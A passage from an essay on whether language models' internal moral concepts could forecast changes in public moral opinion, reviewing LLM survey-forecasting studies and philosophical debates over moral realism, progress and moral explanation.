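| The country spends too little on racial issues | 56 | 52 | 56 | 51 |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 50 | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| Opposed to the death penalty | 37 | 44 | 40 | 40 |

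Acceptance of same-sex relations fell while acceptance of abortion did not, so a forecast that every opinion would become more liberal, or that there would be a general backlash, would have been wrong about one of them. The fall in acceptance of same-sex relations affected every age group, so the arrival of new generations does not explain it. Between 2021 and 2024, acceptance dropped from 79% to 69% among people under 30 and from 53% to 45% among those aged 65 and over.

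Part of the fall could be due to the survey's move from face-to-face interviews to mostly online answers, which began in the pandemic. People may answer sensitive questions more frankly when no interviewer is present, so an online survey could find less acceptance of same-sex relations even if nobody had changed their mind.

The timing does not fit this explanation very well. The method changed most between 2018 and 2021, when acceptance rose by 5 points. Most of the fall came between 2022 and 2024, when the method was much the same. Gallup's polls also recorded a decline. So some of the fall is probably real, though a single survey cannot show whether it will last.

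One bad miss is too little evidence to conclude that language models are bad forecasters, and much stronger models than GPT-4o now exist. But the miss shows why a long record of steady change is a poor test of a forecaster. While acceptance kept rising, a model that captured the causes of the rise would have made nearly the same forecasts as one that could only extend a line. GPT-4o's forecast ranges were also too narrow in general. Across 17 items, the ranges that should have contained the 2024 result 80% of the time did so only 59% of the time.

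### Can newer models recall past change?

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four models from 2026 on changes that had already happened. They used World Values Survey results from 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. The survey has repeatedly asked people about religion, family, politics and morality.

Answers to ten of the survey's questions determine each country's position on a map devised by Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, whose theory of rising security came up earlier as a rival to argument advantage. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to tolerance and self-expression. Daryani and colleagues gave each model a country and a year and asked what share of people there would choose each answer. They then plotted the model's answers on the same map and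 compared its path for each country over time with the real one.

The models described the present well. When the prompt named only the country, they placed it on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position, while the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. They also got the direction of change roughly right. For 83% to 92% of countries, depending on the model, the predicted path was within 90 degrees of the real one. But nearly every country had moved towards secular values and self-expression, so a model could do well on direction by moving all of them the same way.

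Daryani and colleagues shuffled the periods to test whether the models captured the timing of each country's changes. For instance, they compared the change that a model gave for 2005 to 2012 with the country's real change from 2012 to 2017. If a model captures the timing, its changes should match the real ones better in the right order than in a shuffled order. The timing score in the table is the difference in how well they match in the two cases, so a score of zero means that the model did not capture the timing.

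| Model | Share of real change captured | Timing score | Reversals reproduced, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45% | 0.085 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 0.049 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56% | 0.123 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 68% | 0.003 | 0 |

The second column gives each model's median for the ten countries that moved clearly in one direction. All four models captured only about half to two-thirds of the change. Only Gemini and Claude had timing scores clearly above zero, and Claude's only just met that standard. Qwen predicted the largest changes, but its predictions showed no sign of matching when the changes happened.

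The last column covers six countries that changed direction: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if a model's estimates turned sharply at the right survey and moved at least half as far as the survey results. Across four models and six countries, this happened in only four of 24 cases. Claude's estimates for Zimbabwe reversed almost completely at the right survey, but moved only 19% as far as the survey results.

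All of this tests recall, because the surveys were finished by 2023 and the models came out in 2026, so nothing was temporally novel. The models missed most of the reversals even though they could have learned about them from published results. When the prompt gave no year, the survey that best matched a model's answer was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the country's latest one. A forecaster with such an outdated idea of the present would start at a disadvantage.

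Daryani and colleagues point out that the models may contain more history than these prompts brought out. Adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference to how accurately the models placed a country in its latest survey, so naming a date may be a poor way to retrieve that history. Only some of the ten questions concern moral opinions, and others concern topics such as national pride. The study therefore shows that current models describe past changes in values poorly when prompted this way, but it does not measure how well they could forecast moral change.

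### Predicting the next survey

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, trained models to predict changes in values. They divided World Values Survey respondents into 28 groups in China and 23 in the United States, such as American women aged 45 to 59 with higher education and a medium income. They recorded each group's most common answer to each question. They then trained five small open models to predict the answers of 2011 or 2012 from those of the mid-2000s, and tested whether the models could predict the answers of 2017 or 2018.

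In the full version, each prompt also included the likely effects of three major events from the years in between. The researchers chose the events by comparing them with the broad value behind a question, such as security or religion, rather than with its wording. On questions that had also appeared in training, the best model for China scored 81.8 out of 100, while the same model scored 59.8 without extra training, earlier answers or events. The best model for the United States went from 54.1 to 80.2.

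These are large improvements, but the weaker version of each model was given only the group's country, age, sex, education and income, while the stronger version was also given the group's previous answer. Pi and colleagues' main comparisons leave out the obvious baseline of copying that previous answer. The most common answer in a group often stays the same even when some people change their minds. If it stayed the same in 85 of 100 cases, copying would score at least 85 and beat the best model. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether the models predicted any change or mainly learned that answers tend to stay the same.

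To predict the Chinese answers of 2018, the models used events from 2013 to 2017, which a forecaster in 2012 would also have had to predict. All the tested models were also trained on text from after 2018, so they could have learned how people reacted to those events.

The choice of events did matter. Without special training, one model scored 67.3 on the Chinese groups when it had their previous answers but no events. Adding three well-chosen events raised the score to 72.2, but adding three random ones lowered it to 49.6.

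### Do larger models forecast better?

If forecasting improves quickly as models grow, present failures may not matter much. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how fast it improves. They evaluated 85 small models that differed mainly in size and the computing power used to train them, and then 35 larger open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

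Ziems and colleagues took their forecasting task from a study that has followed the same Americans since 1986, asking about their lives and well-being. The models had to use each person's earlier answers to predict how that person answered a question in 2019. The best model got 65% right. Ziems and colleagues estimate that another 5 percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%.

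Models seem to improve much faster at describing present opinion than at forecasting change. Ziems and colleagues also asked the models to predict how people with a given background would answer the World Values Survey. The models did badly on Myanmar, which rarely appears in their training text, but the researchers estimate that about 83 times as much computing power could remove most of the error. If these estimates are right, future models will describe people's current opinions very well but still struggle to predict how those opinions will change.

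Both estimates extend a trend far beyond the data. They also apply only to models trained solely on more text. Today's leading models are also trained to reason and can search for information, and Ziems and colleagues say their results do not predict how such models will perform. The forecasts were also about individuals, whose lives can change for reasons no model could know. Public opinion is an average over many people, so it may be easier to predict.

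### Predicting experiments

Language models have had more success at predicting the results of social science experiments. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature*, a team led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States. In a typical experiment of this kind, some people read a message and others do not, and researchers compare their answers. Ashokkumar's team described imaginary participants to GPT-4, gave it the same messages and questions, and calculated

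predicted effect = average simulated answer with the message − average simulated answer without it

The predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. In an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 for the whole collection at that time, and 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training text ended. Recall cannot explain the 0.90 correlation, so those predictions were both temporally novel and use-novel.

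Most of the experiments were probably similar to others described in GPT-4's training text, so the success is closer to grade 1 than to grade 3. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of expert forecasters. GPT-4's predictions also seem to have contained information that human forecasts lacked. According to Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, combining the two was more accurate than using either alone.

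A model that can tell which arguments will persuade people could help forecast moral change if, as moral argument theory holds, opinions spread because some arguments are more persuasive than others. But like Jansson and Strimling's experiment, studies of this ability usually measure only immediate reactions, while moral change also depends on which arguments people keep hearing.

GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This matters little when a researcher only wants to know which of two messages will work better, but in a long forecast the error builds up. In the earlier example of assisted dying, the formula gave a rise in support from 60% to 75% over twelve years. With the yearly drift doubled, support would reach 86%.

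### Forecasts without a moral feature

No published result seems to show a language model forecasting moral opinions better than a trend line when it could not have learned the outcomes from its training text. GPT-4o could not have learned the outcome it forecast for same-sex relations, but its forecast was slightly worse than a line through the last three figures. The model that forecast 16 American opinions did better than an assumption of no change, but it had been trained on text from most of the period. The argument formula has a better record, because its 2021 forecasts were made in advance and at least matched past trends.

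All of these tests also measure only a network's answers. ProgressGym's 19 numbers and the positions on Daryani and colleagues' map are averages of answers. None of the researchers looked for a moral feature inside the network and checked whether it contributed to the forecasts. A network can forecast an opinion without using any moral concept. GPT-4o's prompt contained a rising series of percentages, and the model might have given a similar answer if the prompt had described them as the share of homes with a dishwasher. Researchers could easily run that comparison, and if the forecast stayed the same, the moral subject would have contributed nothing to it.

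Vintage models offer a way to avoid both recall and ready-made trends, and one experiment has already collected moral judgments from such a model. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people chat with either the vintage model talkie or GPT-5.5, then guess whether the model would call morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Compared with those who chatted with GPT-5.5, those who chatted with talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today.

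Yakura and colleagues studied how the conversation affected people, so they did not compare talkie's judgments with later changes in opinion. That comparison would test foresight more fairly than any of the survey forecasts from modern models, provided that no later text had leaked into talkie's training data. It would still test only talkie's answers, and nobody appears to have checked whether removing a moral feature from talkie or any other model makes such forecasts worse.

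## Would a correct forecast show that the concept tracks moral truth?

Suppose a moral feature did forecast moral change. In 2026 researchers use the feature to score 40 widely accepted practices for wrongness and publish the scores. By 2060 most people condemn nearly all the high-scoring practices and still accept the rest. The answers were in neither the training text nor the labels, and the forecasts get much worse when the researchers remove the feature. A realist would like to conclude that the feature tracks moral truth, meaning that it responds to what is really wrong and not just to people's opinions about it.

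### Four ways to be right

The forecast could have come true for at least four reasons.

| Explanation | Why the forecast came true | What else we should then expect |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The feature responds to what is wrong, and societies gradually come to recognise it | Societies with different starting points reach the same verdicts and keep them |
| Persuasion | The feature responds to whatever people find convincing | It also foresees the spread of mistaken opinions, if people find the case for them convincing |
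| Drift | Values wander without direction, and the forecast was lucky or extended a recent movement | Success fades over longer periods and does not carry over to other societies |
| Influence | The forecast helped to bring the change about | Forecasts that nobody heard about do worse |

There is already some evidence for persuasion, since Strimling and colleagues could use the arguments on each side to partly explain how fast opinions changed, without assuming that any opinion was true. But people can also be persuaded by bad arguments. In 1907 Indiana passed a law for the compulsory sterilisation of people whom officials considered unfit to have children, and about 30 other American states followed. Many educated reformers found the case for these laws convincing. If a feature fixed in 1900 had predicted the laws, that would favour persuasion over truth, assuming that we are right to condemn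 them now.

Realists usually think that good arguments persuade people partly because they are good, so truth and persuasiveness can both help explain a correct forecast. These explanations compete only if an argument's appeal has nothing to do with whether its conclusion is true. Some constructivists see even less of a difference, because they define moral truth as whatever people would accept after free and informed discussion. On that view, a feature that correctly predicted the outcome of such a discussion would be tracking moral truth.

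If values merely drift, each generation will still think it has made progress, because it judges the past by its current values. A correct forecast of future values would then be no reason to adopt them. Karnofsky reports a similar objection in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*. He had proposed trying to make decisions that would look better after a great deal of moral progress, and readers asked why they should care what future generations think of them, when those generations will simply have different views.

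Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the prophecy that led Oedipus's parents to abandon him and so helped bring about what it foretold. Karl Marx's forecast of revolution may be a more recent example, since the leaders of the Russian Revolution had read it. A chatbot that millions of people consult about right and wrong could have a similar effect even if its developers never published a forecast, because the moral feature would influence its everyday answers. Publicizing a forecast can also make it fail, if people resent being told what they will come to believe.

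Testing a vintage language model on the past removes this problem, because a network trained in 2026 cannot have affected a vote in 1967. However, the books it was trained on may have affected that vote. Abolitionist writing could teach a network to condemn slavery and also persuade the people whose later opinions the network forecasts. The forecast would then succeed because the network and the public had learned from the same authors.

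### A claim about the concept and a claim about history

The truth explanation requires that most of the feature's verdicts are true and that opinion usually moves towards the truth. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) explains the end of slavery by similarly assuming that people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time and that slavery is seriously unjust. On these assumptions, people were likely to come to see slavery as unjust and abolish it, whether or not injustice itself can cause anything.

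To see how the two claims combine, let c be the share of the feature's verdicts that are true, and h the share of issues on which opinion moves towards the truth. If the feature's mistakes are unrelated to society's, then

share of correct forecasts = c × h + (1 − c) × (1 − h)

| True verdicts (c) | Opinion moves towards the truth (h) | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
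| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 82% |

An excellent moral concept would forecast no better than a coin flip if history had no moral direction. In the last row, nearly all the feature's verdicts are false and society is getting steadily worse, but the forecasts are as good as in the first row, so we can't tell from a success rate of 82% which of the two cases we are in.

Most people will dismiss the last row because they are confident that abolishing slavery was an improvement. That confidence is reasonable, but it comes from their own moral judgment, not from the forecasts. Someone who thought modern societies were in moral decline could accept every forecast and conclude that the feature reliably picks out false moral views.

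### From 20% to 21%

A correct forecast may add little evidence that the feature tracks moral truth. Suppose we give a 20% prior probability to the explanation that the feature tracks truth and society approaches it, and the only alternative is that the feature tracks what persuades people. If a correct forecast has a probability of 80% under the truth explanation and 75% under the persuasion explanation, then by Bayes's theorem a success raises the probability of the truth explanation from 20% to about 21%.

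P(truth | success) = (0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80) = 0.16 / 0.76 ≈ 0.21

The success raises the probability of the truth explanation from 20% to about 21%. It would take 22 independent successes in a row to raise it above 50%. But each mistake lowers it, because a mistake has a probability of 0.20 on the truth explanation and 0.25 on the persuasion explanation. If the feature is right 80% of the time, reaching 50% takes about 200 forecasts, 160 of them right and 40 wrong. There may not be 200 independent moral changes to forecast, because attitudes to divorce, abortion and homosexuality, for instance, tend to change together.

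Drift is much easier to rule out. If drift gives each forecast a probability of 0.50 and is the only alternative to truth, three successes in a row raise the probability of truth from 20% to 51%. Forecasting can therefore show fairly quickly that moral change has a pattern, but it is a very slow way to find out whether that pattern is related to moral truth.

The best test would be an issue on which the truth and persuasion explanations predict different outcomes. Suppose a correct forecast had a probability of 80% if the concept tracks moral truth and 20% if it tracks what persuades people. One success would then raise the probability that it tracks truth from 20% to 50%. But to choose such an issue, researchers would already have to know which side was right.

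### An arc or a random walk?

The claim about history can be partly tested without knowing which values are correct. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines that a society's values can vary in 26 ways, labelled A to Z, each scored from −1 to +1. One society might score +0.8 on racial equality, while another scores −0.3 because its members think people ought to favour their own race.

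If values follow a random walk, these scores change without any overall direction. No score should be particularly hard to leave, and any trend should be temporary, with opposite trends elsewhere. If there is an arc of history, each value has a correct score that societies tend to approach. Schwitzgebel calls such scores magnetic. Suppose the correct score for value A is +0.8. A society that starts at −0.6 might move to −0.4, then −0.1, back to −0.2, and on to +0.2. A society already near +0.8 should stay there or soon return.

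This would take a survey of many cultures over several centuries, or preferably millennia, and nobody has done one. Schwitzgebel allows that a random walk may keep going in one direction within a culture for decades or even centuries, so a shorter survey could mistake such a run for a lasting trend. The forecasts for 2060 would have the same weakness if they came from one country.

Evidence of an arc would rule out a random walk, but it wouldn't establish that the arc was a moral one. Schwitzgebel credits the philosopher François Kammerer with pointing out other possibilities, such as Capitalist Dominance, on which societies move in the same direction for economic reasons. Societies can converge without discovering a truth, as they have on the similar suits that men in most countries now wear to formal meetings.

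### Huemer's argument from convergence

Huemer thinks history already shows a moral trend toward liberalism. By this he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are. Every country has outlawed slavery, most have abolished torture, and the murder rate in Europe has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

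Huemer argues that anti-realists cannot explain these changes. Evolution is too slow to explain the decline of racism in the 1960s, for example. Explaining each change separately leaves too much to coincidence. Abraham Lincoln may have freed slaves to help win a war, but that doesn't explain why other countries freed theirs. Perhaps slavery became unprofitable as countries industrialised, but votes for women and the decline of torture would each need another explanation. Huemer thinks that all these changes fit one coherent outlook because the outlook is correct and people have a limited ability to recognise moral truth. He compares this to science, where astronomers in Egypt and America now agree about how the world was formed, although the ancient Egyptians and the Iroquois had different stories.

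On his account, every society has a few members who are slightly less biased than the rest and see a little further, but not very far. In 1689 John Locke argued for religious toleration but refused to extend it to atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could argue for wider toleration.

The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Testing Moral Progress* that rational learning should not produce a steady trend. Someone who is 60% sure that an act is wrong, and expects to be 80% sure next year, already has a reason to be more than 60% sure. If people were perfectly rational, nobody could use public information to forecast which way their moral beliefs would move. Huemer can reply that real people move in small steps because they are reluctant to stray far from the views of those around them, so they accept a good argument slowly and predictably. But they would accept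 an argument that was merely persuasive in the same way.

### Change without convergence

Hanson also objects that change is not the same as convergence, and the best recent data support him. Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) used surveys of about 406,000 people in 76 countries to compare answers to 40 questions between 1981 and 2022. The differences between countries grew on 27 of the questions. They grew most on whether homosexuality can be justified, where the standard deviation of the countries' average answers rose by 141%.

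Much of this happened because Western countries changed while many others stayed roughly where they were. Canada and Hong Kong were about equally rich in 2000, and both had roughly doubled their income per person by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30.

A realist can accept this result. If all societies are moving toward the same values but some started earlier, the gaps between them will grow before they shrink. Jackson and Medvedev found that the divergence slowed in the later surveys, which fits this explanation but also fits others. It is harder for a realist to explain why some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who thought obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from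 32% to 49%. If both countries were approaching the truth about obedience, they should not have moved apart from such similar starting points.

Forty years is too short to settle a question about centuries. Even when many countries adopt the same value, their agreement may not be independent evidence of its truth. Social scientists call this Galton's problem. If 20 countries outlawed slavery under pressure from Britain, which used its navy and treaties against the slave trade, their laws are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20.

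### Could wealth explain it?

Hanson thinks wealth explains the trend better than moral learning does, which fits Inglehart's theory of rising security. He adds that an unusual jump in a nation's wealth brings an unusual shift in its values. Jackson and Medvedev found that similarity in wealth best predicted which countries had similar values, in both the first survey and the last.

Huemer doubts that prosperity makes people liberal, because the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure and still oppressed everyone else. Hanson answers that a society's wealth can have effects that an individual's wealth does not. For example, rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, even when rich and poor people in the same society have about the same number.

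The wealth explanation also has problems. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that rising incomes led Western countries, but not most others, to become more tolerant. Wealth and tolerance may also influence each other. *Cultures and Persons* describes Welzel's analysis of 49 nations, in which greater wealth predicted a later rise in the values of freedom and tolerance, and a rise in those values predicted greater wealth.

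Even if wealth does cause moral change, it might do so by helping people find the truth. Rich countries also have more telescopes, but wealth didn't create the moons of Jupiter that telescopes reveal. A realist can say that wealth similarly improves people's moral beliefs by giving them the education and leisure to think about ethics. But we can check what a telescope shows, and we have no similar way to check moral beliefs. A better test would compare societies that became rich without free discussion with poorer ones that had it. If moral learning drives the change, the second group should have changed more.

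### Self-interest and empathy

*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas 2019) gives anti-realists a more complete account. Most people have never liked being bullied, robbed or killed. Nomadic hunter-gatherers everywhere have rules that stop any man from ordering the other men about, so Cofnas argues that a kind of liberalism within the group is very old. Farming led to large populations and rulers with armies, and the majority lost its power to resist. Since then, people have demanded better treatment whenever they had the chance. Peace and prosperity also reduce fear, which makes it easier to feel empathy for strangers, and people who rarely see violence become more sensitive to it.

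Cofnas argues that none of this requires anyone to recognise a moral truth. The men who led the French Revolution demanded liberty and equality, then banned women's political clubs in 1793. If they had discovered that people are moral equals, it is odd that they applied this only to themselves. Huemer could compare them to Locke, who also stopped one step short, but Cofnas's explanation is simpler here because the revolutionaries extended equality only as far as it served their own interests.

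Self-interest works less well for animals, which cannot campaign for better treatment, so Cofnas has to rely on empathy in their case. He argues that natural selection gave us empathy because it helped our ancestors look after relatives and cooperate with others, not because it revealed moral facts. Some realists reply that empathy with a slave is a way of perceiving that slavery is wrong. Empathy's evolutionary origin does not by itself refute them, since eyesight also evolved for practical reasons, but they still have to explain why empathy should be a reliable guide to moral facts.

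Arvan (2021) argues in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* that Cofnas's account is weak partly because it assumes that self-interest cannot lead people to moral truth. On a contract theory of morality, the right rules are those that self-interested people would agree to if none of them could dominate the others. If that theory is correct, people who pursue their own interests on increasingly equal terms will approach moral truth, even if they never think about ethics. This would not defend Huemer's view that moral truths are independent of what anyone wants, but a constructivist might accept it.

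Cofnas thinks that realism and anti-realism make largely the same prediction about whether societies will become liberal, so the liberal trend supports neither, and he does not claim to have refuted realism. The figures of 0.80 and 0.75 rest on a similar assumption. If he is right, we would have learned a great deal about how societies change from a feature that predicted the whole liberal trend, but almost nothing about whether morality is objective.

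### Bentham's best prediction

Moral theories have made apparent predictions too. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on happiness, sometimes point out that early members of their school supported reforms long before they were popular. A striking example is *Offences Against One's Self* (Bentham, 1978), an essay written in about 1785 on sex between men, which English law then punished by hanging. Bentham writes that he had tried for years to find a good reason for such severity, and had found none in the principle of utility.

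Bentham goes through the possible harms of sex between men one by one. He argues that both partners are willing and enjoy it, and that nobody else has anything to fear from it. Montesquieu had claimed that it made men weak, but Bentham points out that it was common among the ancient Greeks and Romans, who were known for their strength and courage. He answers those who feared for the size of the population that, on this reasoning, monks deserve to be "roasted alive by a slow fire". Parliament decriminalised private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967, 182 years after Bentham wrote this.

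The essay has some features of a novel prediction. Bentham calls the practice an abomination and a perverted taste, so he does not appear to have adopted utilitarianism to justify something he already approved of. He was nervous about how readers would react, though, and may have chosen these words to protect himself. He also left the essay unpublished, so it cannot have helped to bring about the reform. This lack of influence makes the essay a better test of the theory, although *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* treats it as a reason to doubt that better moral philosophy leads to better societies.

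However, Bentham said what the law ought to be, not what it would become. To turn his argument into a forecast, we have to add that societies tend to adopt good laws. We also have to add a date, because a forecast with no deadline can never fail. For example, the Indian emperor Ashoka issued an edict against the slaughter of animals in the third century BC, and more than 2,200 years later his admirers can still say that other societies will eventually do the same.

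### Counting the failures

People remember this essay because later opinion came to agree with Bentham. To judge whether it is evidence for his theory, we would also need to count his unpopular conclusions that did not catch on. In other manuscripts from the same period, he argued that torture could sometimes be justified, but international law now always forbids it. He dismissed natural rights as "nonsense upon stilts", but governments today routinely appeal to human rights. He also wanted a private company to put the poor to work in a national chain of supervised houses, which nobody built. Even the essay on sex between men contains a mistake about harm. A commenter on *High energy ethics and general moral relativity* notes that Bentham considered masturbation more damaging to health than any other practice he discussed.

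Bentham is also one of many moral theorists, and we hear most about those who now look far-sighted. If 20 theorists each defended ten unpopular reforms, and every reform had a 30% chance of eventual success whatever its merits, there would be about a 62% chance that at least one theorist would see six or more of their reforms succeed. Later readers may well credit that theorist with foresight.

A fair count would start with a complete list of each theorist's unpopular recommendations, compiled by someone who did not know which had succeeded, and would compare rival theorists. In the 1790s Immanuel Kant condemned sex between men and insisted that murderers must be executed, so Bentham would score higher on those two questions in much of the world. Nobody appears to have made such a count over a full range of questions. A moral feature's forecasts should be counted the same way. If the feature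 gives high scores for wrongness to 300 accepted practices and society later condemns 12 of them, the report should include the other 288 too.

### When a society moves the wrong way

Some of the forecasts will fail, and a realist may then say that the feature was right and society regressed. This can be a fair reply, because if there are moral truths, a society can stop believing them. But if the realist counts any movement towards the forecast as progress and any movement away from it as regress, no result could count against the feature, and so no result could support it.

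Le Verrier faced a similar problem in astronomy. After his success with Neptune, he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades without finding it, and general relativity later explained the drift without it. Proposing Neptune and Vulcan was reasonable because other people could check whether they existed. Continuing to believe in Vulcan with no evidence except the orbit it was supposed to explain would have been ad hoc.

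A claim of moral regress needs the same kind of independent support. In 1929 a committee of the German parliament voted to repeal the law against sex between men. Anyone who then forecast decriminalisation would have been wrong, because in 1935 the Nazis made the law harsher. The realist has a good case for regress here. The government had closed newspapers and imprisoned its opponents, which ended the free discussion through which people could learn. We can establish this without deciding whether the law was just. The explanation also implies that reform should resume once free discussion returns. It did, but slowly, with West Germany keeping the Nazi version of the law until 1969.

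The recent fall in American acceptance of same-sex relations involved no comparable suppression of debate. A realist who calls it moral regress needs other evidence that people's judgment had got worse, such as the spread of a factual falsehood that changed their minds. If the only evidence is the fall itself, the claim is as ad hoc as belief in the planet Vulcan.

It would help if researchers stated beforehand which conditions make moral opinion unreliable, such as censorship, war or organised deception. They would then have to apply the list to successes as well as failures. If a government imprisons everyone who disagrees with the forecast opinion, and polls then show that the opinion has spread, that result should not count in the feature's favour.

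Even a fair appeal to regress protects the claim about the concept by weakening the claim about history. Sauer (2025) quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who thinks that the wars of the twentieth century destroyed any expectation of steady moral progress. Suppose the realist concedes so many regressions that opinion moves towards the truth on only 60% of issues instead of 90%. Even if 90% of the feature's verdicts are true, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so only 58% of its forecasts should succeed. If 82% of them had succeeded, the feature would have predicted opinion much better than a good guide to moral truth should, and persuasion would be the more likely explanation.

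## Could a moral concept predict facts that are not opinions?

A moral feature might predict opinion well just because it responds to whatever persuades people. That explanation would be less convincing if the feature also predicted something that isn't an opinion, such as how many workers would run away from a plantation. Such predictions are grade 4 on the novelty scale.

An advantage of predicting such facts is that people can record them without deciding whether anything was right or wrong. Royal Navy clerks wrote an R, for "run", beside the names of deserters, whatever they thought of life in the navy. People can also count strikes, broken treaties or deaths from hunger. These records may be inaccurate, since slaveholders did not advertise for every runaway and a frightened official could mistake a rumour for a plot. But these are mistakes about what happened, and historians can often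 find them by comparing sources.

### The burning cat and the proton

A correct prediction of this kind would support realism only if injustice or wrongness helped to explain the outcome. Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, doubts that moral facts explain anything we observe. In his example, you turn a corner, see some youths set fire to a cat, and see at once that it is wrong. He compares this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." We need to suppose that a proton made the trail to explain the physicist's thought, but we can explain yours with only the burning cat and the moral sense you acquired while growing up. Whether the act really is wrong seems "totally irrelevant". Even if the youths burned the cat because it was wrong, Harman thinks their belief that it was wrong explains what they did, not the wrongness itself.

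The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied that we often use moral facts to explain things. In a passage quoted in Sinclair's *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism* (2011), he writes that "injustice, like poverty, can provoke rebellions". Sturgeon also thought that strong opposition to slavery first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries partly because slavery in the British and French colonies and the United States was worse than earlier kinds.

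Sturgeon proposed a test of whether an assumption is relevant to a fact, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's (2009) notes on the debate. If the assumption is irrelevant, "that fact would have obtained" even if the assumption had been false. Two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. So if the youths had not been doing anything wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as washing the cat, and you would not have thought it wrong. By this test, the wrongness of what they did is relevant to your judgment that it was wrong.

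Sturgeon's test seems too easy to pass, though. A warrior code might hold that being whipped is shameful. If an enslaved man had not been shamed by its standards, nobody would have whipped him, and he might not have run away. The code's verdict also passes the test, but hardly anyone would conclude that the code is true.

Another reply to Harman is that evidence for a claim need not be something the claim explains. For example, a long afternoon in the sun is evidence that someone will have sunburn tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunburn does not explain the afternoon. *Moral Explanation* (2021) argues that, if so, we can test moral principles much as we test scientific ones. The reply may well be right, but it does not help the no-miracles argument, which depends on truth explaining success.

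### How injustice might cause unrest

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes how injustice could have effects. On his account, an arrangement is morally right to the extent that fully informed people would rationally approve of it if they counted everyone's interests equally. A society that discounts the interests of some group falls short of this standard and has "a potential for dissatisfaction and unrest".

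Railton compares this to explaining why a roof collapsed. We might say that the roof fell because the rafters ought to have been thicker for a house that gets so much snow. "Ought" is informative because roofs that fall short of the standard tend to collapse. Similarly, he thinks societies that fall short of the moral standard tend to come under pressure from the people whose interests they discount, and that this pressure can push those societies towards fairer rules.

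The potential for unrest may remain hidden for a long time. People may have grown up wanting no more than they are allowed, or they may be too scattered or too frightened to act together. Unrest becomes more likely when repression weakens, when the group gains new resources, or when its members stop believing that change is impossible.

Cohen (1997) applies a similar idea to slavery in *The arc of the moral universe*. According to Blake's (2012) review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, Cohen argues that slavery was unjust because it conflicted with the "material well-being, autonomy, and dignity" of slaves. The same facts led slaves to resist, despite the great harm this brought them, and led other people to oppose slavery morally, so on this account slavery ended partly because it was unjust.

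Blake doubts that injustice tells us much about how long an institution will last, because people are good at persuading themselves that unjust institutions are fair. He adds that many of slavery's worst features returned to the American South after federal troops withdrew. Railton himself points out that plantation slavery in the Americas lasted hundreds of years. According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill thinks the best historical research, much of it by Christopher Brown, suggests that abolition was not inevitable.

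The end of slavery is therefore a poor test of whether injustice has effects. There were few independent abolitions, and each had many causes. Flight and revolt are more promising because they happened in thousands of places, often while the institution itself survived. The two accounts suggest several predictions:

- Among workplaces that are equally easy to leave, more workers will run away from the more unjust ones.
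- Revolts will follow signs that resistance can succeed. *Is violence sometimes a legitimate right* describes how the slave revolution in Haiti encouraged plots in the southern United States.
- The weaker party to an unfair agreement will break it once that party becomes stronger.
- Rules against theft and violence will become fair earlier than rules about slavery or caste, because almost anyone can be a thief's victim, while slaves can do little to threaten their owners.

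Railton makes the last prediction himself. He also notes that some groups, such as children and future generations, cannot organise to defend their interests. Caged hens cannot either, so a feature could be accurate about how we treat them even though there is no revolt to predict.

### Scoring labour regimes

Suppose researchers collect descriptions of 300 labour regimes (ways of organising and controlling work), from plantation slavery to paid farm work, each covering conditions in a single year. They remove names, places, moral words and any hint of what happened later, then use a moral feature to score each regime for injustice from 0 to 10. After scoring every regime, they look up how many workers left without permission over the next ten years. Nobody appears to have done this, so the figures below are invented.

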